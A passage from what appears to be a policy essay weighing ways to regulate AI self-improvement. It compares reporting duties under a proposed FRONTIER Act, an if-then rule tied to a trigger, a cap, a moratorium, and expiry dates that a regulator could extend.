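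Such a rule depends on good information, so it also needs reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would create some of these duties, according to IFP. Its duties on internal use resemble New York's, but developers would send their confidential risk summaries to the Commerce Department. Voters and companies would lose little if self-improvement then stalled.

The ranks don't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Someone who thinks that acceleration is likely and could end in catastrophe should choose the moratorium, because gaining time would matter more than everything in the middle column. Someone who thinks the chance of this is tiny should choose only reporting. The if-then rule suits people who are unsure but trust the trigger. If they expect companies to hide the evidence or lobby to move the threshold, a cap that starts on a fixed date becomes more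 attractive.

An expiry date would reduce the burden of both the cap and the moratorium if the danger failed to appear. A legislature could let the limits lapse after two years unless it voted to renew them, so supporters would have to show that the danger was still plausible. But opponents could then end the limits just by blocking a vote. To address this, the law could let a regulator extend the limits once, for six months, if companies had withheld evidence that lawmakers needed.
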